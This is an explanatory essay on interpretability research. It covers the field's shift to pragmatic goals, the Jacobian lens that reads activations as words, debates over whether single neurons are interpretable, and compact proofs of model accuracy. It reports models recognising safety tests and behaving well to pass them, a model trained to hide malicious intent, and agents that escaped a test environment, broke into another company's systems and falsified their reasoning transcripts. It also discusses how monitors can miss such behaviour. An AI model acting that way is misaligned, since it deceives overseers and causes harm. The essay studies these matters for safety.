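In 2023 Neel Nanda and his colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm of a network that adds. He went on to lead the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which announced in December 2025 that it no longer aimed to reverse engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new goal as making progress on the problems that most need solving for advanced AI to go well.

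Their main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the usual tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had not explained how the model recognises a test, but they had shown that the 0% could not be trusted. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) emphasised that the method was simple and that more complex ones had been less effective.

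The DeepMind team's reasons come mostly from the field's record. They see real progress, but all of it came from what they call "highly-incomplete but useful understanding", and near-complete reverse-engineering still looked far out of reach. They also think they had been measuring the wrong thing. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, scoring them on how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

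The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards the larger aim. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises designing new methods only after those have failed.

Neel Nanda and his colleagues can't rule out that the older aim of ambitious reverse-engineering would work with enough time, and they don't want everyone to give up on it. They also accept work driven by curiosity, as long as the projects have a time limit and a proxy task as a check. Nanda sounds less hopeful in an interview with Robert Wiblin, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*: "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out."

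One reader of the announcement objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries around their uses, and asked what would have become of Newton or Darwin if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes in small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the new programme, argues that if research on a model's internals has to beat simpler methods that never look inside, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. That seems a real danger. The Sonnet 4.5 result scored well and explained little, but it was enough for its purpose, which was to decide whether to believe a safety test.

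Anthropic's team moved in a similar direction a year later. In 2025 Amodei had written that recent breakthroughs convinced him "we are now on the right track" towards understanding how AI systems work inside. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of the mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was proving practical.

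Lindsey's other reasons are about urgency. Companies watch for bad behaviour largely by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but no longer expects all of that research to take the form of a list of parts and their connections.

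### Turning activations into words

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, one of the tools behind this shift. The lens turns the activations at one point in a model into a ranked list of words.

A language model does something like this in its last layer, where it multiplies the residual stream by a fixed table, W, to get a score for every word it could produce next. An older method, the logit lens, applies W to earlier layers, but often produces nonsense because those layers store information in a different format. The Jacobian lens converts the information to the last layer's format before applying W.

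To build the translation, researchers work out how much each number in the last layer would change, at the current word and at later ones, if they nudged each number in the earlier layer. Mathematicians call a table of such rates of change a Jacobian. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h

For activations h from a new text, the lens then computes

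softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A toy model might have only two numbers in its residual stream and two words in its vocabulary. In the last layer, the first number is the score for "wall" and the second is the score for "orange". In an earlier layer the two numbers are 3 and 1, so the logit lens would rank "wall" first. But in this example, raising the first number by 1 in that earlier layer raises the final score for "wall" by 0.2 and the final score for "orange" by 1, on average. Raising the second number by 1 raises the score for "wall" by 1 and the score for "orange" by 0.1, on average. The translated scores are therefore (0.2 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 1.6 for "wall" and (1 × 3) + (0.1 × 1) = 3.1 for "orange".

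The averaging matters because an activation can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one text. The average shows which words the activation tends to make more likely across many texts, including words the model may never output.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through, "orange" was the lens's top word across a range of layers. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven".

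They also checked that these words reflect something the model uses. They prompted the model to think of a sport and name it, then swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and the model named rugby. Across fourteen categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. They then split the model's pattern for each concept into the part the lens captures and the rest. The captured part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest worked in 5%.

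The lens therefore reads a small part of the activations that strongly affects what the model can report and its more complicated reasoning. The model still writes fluently when that part is suppressed. This may be the right part to read for someone looking for hidden plans. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the readout even where the model's visible behaviour was unremarkable.

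The lens can name only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in a text) appears as two separate words. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the ideas are related. Some lists make no sense to anyone, including most of those from roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to positions in the text that distort the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings.

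Other methods produce whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had taken a situation for a test without saying so.

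By de Regt's criterion this is a large gain, because far more people can read a sentence than an attribution graph. But it also makes mistakes harder to spot. Nothing in the training directly rewards faithful descriptions, and a fluent description can include things that were never in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. The Jacobian lens is less prone to this problem because its words come from a fixed calculation.

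The Anthropic researchers who introduced the lens recommend it for flagging transcripts that people should review, but decline to claim that it is sufficient for monitoring or that every sophisticated plan must show up in it. In their experiments, well-practised computations bypassed the part of the activations that the lens reads, so a bad habit that training had reinforced often enough might bypass it too. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

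### What a clean result can show

The main objection to settling for partial understanding is that it can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Nanda accepts this. He expects interpretability to help "*demonstrate* misalignment", but says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim, and that a tool would reveal such an aim half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds an aim, the model certainly has one. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim falls only to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. With a tool that works 90% of the time, it would fall to about 1%. But nobody knows the true detection rate. Researchers can measure how often a tool finds aims that they planted themselves, but the tool might be unable to detect an aim that arose in some other way, and then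 finding nothing would leave the chance at 10%. Developers who keep retraining a model until the tool finds nothing may even be selecting for aims it can't detect.

This complicates the view that understanding need only be good enough for its purpose. Probably the most important purpose is to make sure that a model contains nothing dangerous. That means ruling out danger anywhere in the model, which may require something close to the complete understanding that both teams have stopped pursuing.

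Nanda replies that the tools can be worth having without providing that assurance. He doubts that any current line of research will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, and thinks that helping with the systems that come before it would justify the investment. Ordinary tests don't prove that nothing is wrong either, as the 0% result for Sonnet 4.5 showed.

Combining several imperfect checks might also achieve what no single check can. In the example above, two independent tools that each work half the time would reduce the chance to under 3%. An incident in July 2026 shows why a second kind of check would help. AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own reasoning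 and on the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and had falsified parts of about 7% of those the investigators evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody read the model's activations.

However, the calculation is valid only if the checks fail independently, and these checks may not. A habit so well practised that it never shows up in the Jacobian lens is also unlikely to show up in the model's written reasoning.

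The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is working on a more direct answer. Testing alone can't rule out very rare failures. After a million tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in a million (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures a day for a model that handles a billion requests daily. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to calculate the rate from the learned algorithm itself, without observing a failure. Researchers would record the structure that forms in a model during training, use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that estimate. Winer calls this a "hoped-for pipeline". It would require a description of the model that people or programs can calculate with, which is much more than a list of words from a lens.

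## Whether single neurons carry meaning on their own

Calculating a network's failure rate from its learned algorithm, as the Alignment Research Center wants to do, requires describing the algorithm in terms of some unit. Neurons are the easiest candidates to obtain because they are already part of the network, so nobody has to train a second network to find them. By 2023 much of the field had abandoned neurons as units, but in late 2026 several groups argued that this had been a mistake.

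The dispute mixes up three claims that need different evidence. One is that most neurons can be given a short label. Another is that the label predicts when the neuron will be active and what it will do. The third, a much bigger claim, is that the labels add up to an understanding of the network.

### Early tests on image networks

David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues tested labels on a large scale in 2017, using a method they called network dissection. They started with images in which people had outlined and named objects, parts and textures. For each neuron in an image network, they marked where its activation was in its highest 0.5%. They then calculated a score by dividing the area where the marked and outlined regions overlapped by the total area the two covered. If a neuron's marks cover 500 pixels, the outlined lamps cover 700, and 200 pixels are in both, the score is 200/1,000, or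 20%.

Many neurons matched a nameable concept, but the standard was lenient. Any score above 4% counted as a match, so 47 shared pixels would have been enough in this example. Bau and colleagues got a more impressive result from a control, in which they rotated a layer at random so that each new axis mixed many neurons but the layer kept the same information. The number of concepts with a match fell sharply. Some concepts were therefore aligned with individual neurons, even though the layer could have stored the same information without that alignment.

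In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues asked whether such neurons matter more than others. They scored each neuron's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class of image and μ_rest its average for the other classes. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. When they removed neurons, the selective ones turned out to matter no more to the network's accuracy than the unselective ones. Hu and colleagues cite this work in explaining why researchers began to look for units larger than the neuron.

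A follow-up by Zhou, Bau and two colleagues the same year showed that the result depends on what one measures. Removing a single neuron hardly affected overall accuracy but could badly damage accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity was a good guide to which neurons mattered to a class. If removing a neuron lowers accuracy on one class out of 1,000 by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 points. Morcos and colleagues were right that a clear label doesn't make a neuron important to the network as a whole, but their test could easily miss a neuron that matters to only one class.

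### Very low scores for language models

Neurons in language models looked much less interpretable. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with about 307,000 neurons. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and proposed a description. It then predicted the activations on other passages from the description alone, and the score measured how closely the predictions followed the real values. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. In the same year Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

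Researchers mostly attributed the low scores to superposition and turned to sparse autoencoders. But bad descriptions of orderly neurons could also produce low scores, and polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a network with room for every feature can still have polysemantic neurons. The rotated network in section 3, for example, had two neurons for two distinctions, and each neuron responded to both only because of the angle. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large language models, and they point out that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

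### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

Cammarata helped write "Zoom In", and his October 2026 essay is partly a retraction. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and thinks he and his colleagues misread both of their best-known examples of tangled neurons.

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), reports that Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron is an ordinary shape detector, and labelling it a detector of cats and cars is misleading. Showing the network V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car could test this.

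The other example is the circuit in which a car neuron seemed to spread its information across several dog neurons. In 2020 Cammarata and his colleagues interpreted this as a way to store the car feature until a later layer needed it, without using a separate neuron. For this storage to be useful, some later neuron would need weights that pick out that particular mixture, but Cammarata says none has them. "Zoom In" showed no other such circuit, and he knows of none published since. The toy models in section 2 still show that superposition can happen, but his point removes the main example of it from a real image network.

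He proposes "recursive generalization" instead. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, and during training it comes to detect related patterns, then patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic.

The two explanations make different predictions about how a neuron's jobs are related. Under superposition, the jobs can be an arbitrary mixture, so knowing one tells a researcher almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, a series of small steps should connect them. An imaginative person can find such steps between almost any two things, so watching the offshoots appear in order during training is much better evidence than noticing a resemblance in the finished network. Cammarata says the pattern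 has held wherever he has looked.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When the network was retrained with later architectural improvements, which engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn, 99–100% of them were, although the network's size and training data stayed the same. So at least in this network, much of the difficulty of interpreting neurons came from a fixable fault in the design.

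Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks resort to superposition when they run out of neurons, individual neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. He reports that they covered broader concepts instead. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars, where a larger network had several for different kinds.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026), a mathematical analysis from the same month, supports half of this. It proves that if the world consists of distinct concepts that rarely appear together, and activations can't be negative, the best code gives each concept its own neuron. But when there are fewer neurons than concepts, the theorem predicts that each concept will spread over many neurons. Cammarata's small networks may have avoided this by merging similar concepts, which leaves fewer to represent. Retraining an image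 classifier can't show whether large language models do the same.

### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model from China, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The ReLU neurons in section 1 never go below zero, but many newer language models use neurons that multiply two weighted sums together:

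a = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are the two sums, and SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)) is a smoother version of ReLU that acts as a gate. If g is 2, the gate gives 1.76, so the activation a is 2.64 when u is 1.5 and −2.64 when u is −1.5. If g is −2, the gate gives only −0.24 and the neuron is nearly shut off. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed direction, so a negative activation shifts the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one.

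A neuron's two poles can have unrelated jobs, so the percentage of poles with one main job can slightly overstate the percentage of neurons in which each pole has one main job. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, each pole has one main job in about 81% of neurons.

Cammarata himself warns against relying on the number, which changes with how many weak activations the auditor includes. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. The number also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one or two. The auditing tool can also make a neuron seem to have more jobs than it does. It gave a neuron for the *Titanic* some unrelated jobs because it looked only at earlier text, and missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

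The change from 1.7% to 90% is not a measure of progress, because the OpenAI score measured how well a description predicted activations, whereas Cammarata's figure counts jobs. The model under study and the AI systems that wrote the descriptions had also changed. The 90% figure is best read as an experienced researcher's estimate that most strong activations in current models have a recognisable theme, which is much more than most of his colleagues believed in 2023.

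### Removing the weak activations

Firmer evidence came in November from Cammarata's colleagues. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons of each MLP layer into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token (a word or part of one).

In a layer, the experts chosen for each token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If most of a neuron's influence comes from its strong activations, its label doesn't have to account for the weak ones, which are the hardest to interpret.

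The result is evidence about neurons in particular, because most other ways of dividing up the layer would fail this test. A random rotation of the 4,096 activations would make each new value a mix of thousands of old ones. The new values would follow a bell curve, and the largest 7.8% of them would hold only about 38% of the total squared activation, so discarding the rest would lose most of the signal.

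Tigges and colleagues call the damage "modest", which seems fair. But it isn't negligible, so those weak activations contribute something to the model's performance. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as in the example in section 3, a model trained with 56% of the compute would have a loss 2.9% higher.

The test also left out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted those neurons and found that the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons. When the same selection applied to all the neurons, the model needed 12% of them to keep the loss within the same limit.

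The same study repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Among models without experts, the larger models in each family needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose, because the larger models have so many more.

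| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one label per second, a person would need about 79 hours to read the 286,000 labels for a single token.

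The comparison is slightly unfair to large models because they have lower losses, so 2.9% allows them a smaller absolute error. For example, 2.9% is 0.087 on a loss of 3 but 0.058 on a loss of 2. This probably explains some of the 20-fold increase, but hardly all of it. Despite the study's title, a model that uses more neurons per token isn't necessarily less clean in Cammarata's sense, since each of the 286,000 neurons could have one clear function. The author plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

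Neurons inside experts look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few different tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens into groups with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not be true of the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

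### Whether the labels predict anything

Checking a neuron's label against the examples used to write it is a very weak test. Tigges and colleagues examined what a neuron does as well as the text that activates it. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

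AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these estimates. Switching a neuron off harms the predictions of the network that contains it, and the estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage. An AI system also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

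Random text is an easy comparison, which makes the 95% less impressive. Passages about Colorado and passages about the western states in general would both be easy to tell from random text, so the test wouldn't show which description of a neuron was right. The 95% also means less when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in 1 passage out of 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time both for passages that activate it and for those that don't. Among 10,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flags 495 of the others, so only 16% of the flagged passages activate it.

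The other two tests are harder to pass. Repairing damage requires getting the activation strength roughly right on each token. Writing text that activates the neuron more strongly than any previous text is a successful prediction about an untried input, but it shows only that the described pattern activates the neuron. Other patterns might activate it too.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a reader who writes as testingthewaters asked how well the descriptions would hold up on strange text, such as gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and puzzles whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt. Such tests matter because people want to understand networks partly to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations. The BERT neuron in section 4 is a reason to run them, since its clear pattern vanished on a different set of texts.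 The same reply proposes a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should help people predict what the model will do better than they could by reading the prompt.

Another risk is that the methods would produce tidy descriptions of anything. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point to cases where standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The best protection is to run the same procedure on random directions, each a random mixture of neurons, as Bau and colleagues did with their rotated layer. If random directions get equally short and accurate descriptions, the quality of the descriptions comes from the describer rather than the neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction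 baselines for this kind of comparison in their study of neurons' roles.

### Labelling a neuron by what it adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that earlier researchers paid too much attention to what activates a neuron. A neuron can only add or subtract its one fixed direction, whatever activates it. Shone and Dunlap read that direction with the Jacobian lens, the tool from the previous section that turns activations into words.

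One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John", which is part of the tool's name and the answer to the Gospel question. Judged only by the topics of the questions, the neuron would seem to have unrelated jobs. An automated description of the texts that activate it does not mention the name.

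Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers a worry that each layer might encode concepts in its own way, so that people would have to work out the meanings again for every layer.

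The 1% figure is only as reliable as the lens, which could miss a second concept that has no single-word name. The "John" example also shows the limits of this kind of label. The label is accurate and explains why the neuron takes part in both answers, but the neuron's activity doesn't show whether the model was representing the idea of breaking into computers.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that other training had hidden in a model. Labels that only sounded plausible would not produce these results, so the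 claim that many labels have some predictive value looks secure.

### Where superposition should occur

Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not among the neurons.

The residual stream needs superposition much more than the MLP neurons do because it is much smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each of the 32 MLP layers has 14,336 neurons, so 458,752 neurons add their directions to that list, and the directions have to overlap. Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that the drawbacks of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefits.

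Her other evidence comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into simpler components. It found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, so the components did not have to share neurons. However, VPD would give the same result if it missed many components.

One difficulty is that a language model seems to store more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap's work suggests how this could be possible without superposition. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model output a fact incorrectly, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. If facts depend on combinations of neurons with general meanings, a few neurons can represent many facts. Twenty neurons that are each on or off have more than a million combinations.

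Other researchers at Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), still start from the older view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, writing that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context. But they agree with Linsefors about the residual stream, and they conclude from this that even if every unit had a perfectly clear meaning, unrelated units would still appear to be connected because their directions overlap. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of only about 1/64, but if 10,000 unrelated neurons were active at a strength of 1, their stray effects on a later neuron would typically add up to about 1.6. Olah's plan in section 2 was to understand the neurons and then read the weights between them. Neurons with clear meanings would help greatly with the first step, but the second would still be hard.

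### Whether the labels add up

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly dispute the step from readable neurons to a readable network. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's idea as little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. The same summary cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as saying that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

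Potts's description fits the essay, which was presented as a working hypothesis, better than it fits the experiments that followed. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be right, because someone could know the main function of 90% of a machine's parts and still be able to explain hardly anything the whole machine does. Neither figure is based on an agreed measure of understanding.

There is evidence that labelled neurons can be combined into explanations, at least for small tasks. In November 2025 the research group Transluce built circuits directly from neurons. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), their circuits for matching verbs to subjects were about as small and as faithful as ones made from sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour.

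Learned features may also be more similar to neurons than their users assumed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features match single neurons, pointing in the same direction and activating at the same times. The strongest neurons explained most of the model's computation and were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. The remaining transcoder features changed when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, which suggests that some of them reflect the transcoder more than the model. But they represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did. It therefore makes sense to try neurons first, without assuming that they capture everything.

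Even a complete and accurate list of neuron labels would leave out attention, since only the MLP layers have neurons. It might also fail to explain how the neurons work together, as in the section 4 dispute over rearrangements of five objects. The formulas for neurons in networks that add modulo 113 describe them far better than anyone can describe a language model's neurons, yet researchers kept arguing about which algorithm such networks use.

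## Whether a short description of a trained network exists

Even a fairly small language model has too many neurons for anyone to hold a label for each in mind, so understanding the model as a whole would require a much shorter description. Lillicrap and Kording, who compared tic-tac-toe with Go, doubted that a capable network has a short description. Whether they are right depends on what the description must preserve and who must be able to use it.

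### Description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits in a message from which a computer can reconstruct it. The shortest such message is the shortest program that prints the object, and its length is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million zeros has very low Kolmogorov complexity, but most strings don't, because there are far more strings than short programs. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

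A "short description" of a network can mean a short description of its weights, one of its behaviour (the output it gives for each input), or one that a person can follow. A network can have any one of these without the other two.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned by playing against itself, without a dataset of human games. Winer points out that a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning procedure, and a random seed, are in principle enough to reproduce it. Its weights therefore have a short description, but someone who has read that program can't say why the network rates one move above another.

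One sentence can describe what the network that adds modulo 113 does. But if its starting weights were truly random, an exact description of its trained weights has to include all the information about the starting weights that remains after training.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's view that understanding is closely related to compression. They add that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the file it came from. An encyclopedia, by contrast, may run to millions of words, but a reader can understand the entry on volcanoes without having read the one on Vienna. A long description of a network could be useful in the same way if its entries were largely independent, but not if every line depended on all the others. How much of the description a person needs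 at once seems to matter more than its total length.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that measures an explanation by how much it shortens a proof of the network's accuracy. Wu and colleagues later applied this test to networks that combine rearrangements.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights and no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

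All the networks used much the same method. The network divides its attention among the four numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as a number one smaller. It then adds to the score of each possible answer in proportion to the attention that number received. For the input 50, 49, 12, 3, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets about 23%, so the answer is 50. The margin is much smaller for an input like 50, 49, 49, 49, where the 50 gets 53% and the three 49s together get 47%, but the answer is still 50.

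A proof in this setting is a calculation on the weights that gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Its length is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 141 trillion operations.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes averages. If no single smaller number can push a wrong answer ahead of the right one, a mixture of smaller numbers can't either. The proof therefore only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number (which has a special role because the network gives its answer at that position) and one other. This takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than the longer proof. But an input counts as a failure if any of its simplified versions might fail in some order,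 so the guarantee is lower.

The shortest proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, using less knowledge of the mechanism | 2 million | 34.9% |

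The last two rows differ only in whether we know that some parts of the calculation hardly vary with one of the numbers. Suppose, for example, that a total has two parts. The first is 0 in case A and 10 in case B. The second is 10 in case A and 0 in case B, give or take 1, so the total is never below 9. Someone who adds the worst value of each part, 0 and −1, can guarantee only −1. If she knows that the second part depends almost entirely on the case, she can add its average in each case to the first part, which gives 10 either way, and then subtract 1 for the variation. This guarantees 9 for about the same effort.

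Gross and colleagues also found that more accurate explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. Attention in these networks depends on a table of 64 × 64 numbers, and one pattern in the table was about 620 times as strong as the next. Two lists of 64 numbers therefore reproduce nearly all of the table. Some proofs approximated the table by that pattern alone, and their guarantees were higher for networks in which the approximation was more accurate.

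This is good evidence that a trained network can contain parts with very short descriptions. But the best of the shortest proofs gave a guarantee almost 30 percentage points lower than the brute-force proof did. This is partly because a proof must allow for the worst possible combination of small errors. If 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 100, but someone who can't prove that the signs are random has to allow for 10,000. Gross and colleagues met this problem when they separately simplified the tables of weights that determine attention. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

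They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. That would limit proofs much more than explanations, because "the errors look random and mostly cancel" is a short description and may well be true.

Later work applied the same standard to MLP layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add, and replaces a long list of neurons with one formula by treating the sum over a layer's neurons as an approximation to the area under a curve. For a layer with 100,000 weights and 10,000 possible inputs, checking every input takes about a billion multiplications. The paper aims for a guarantee that requires an amount of computation that grows only with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, about 110,000 in this case.

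Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to construct such a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Features that share a neuron loosen the guarantee, so the method would work best on networks whose neurons each serve mainly one feature.

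### Estimating behaviour more cheaply than by sampling

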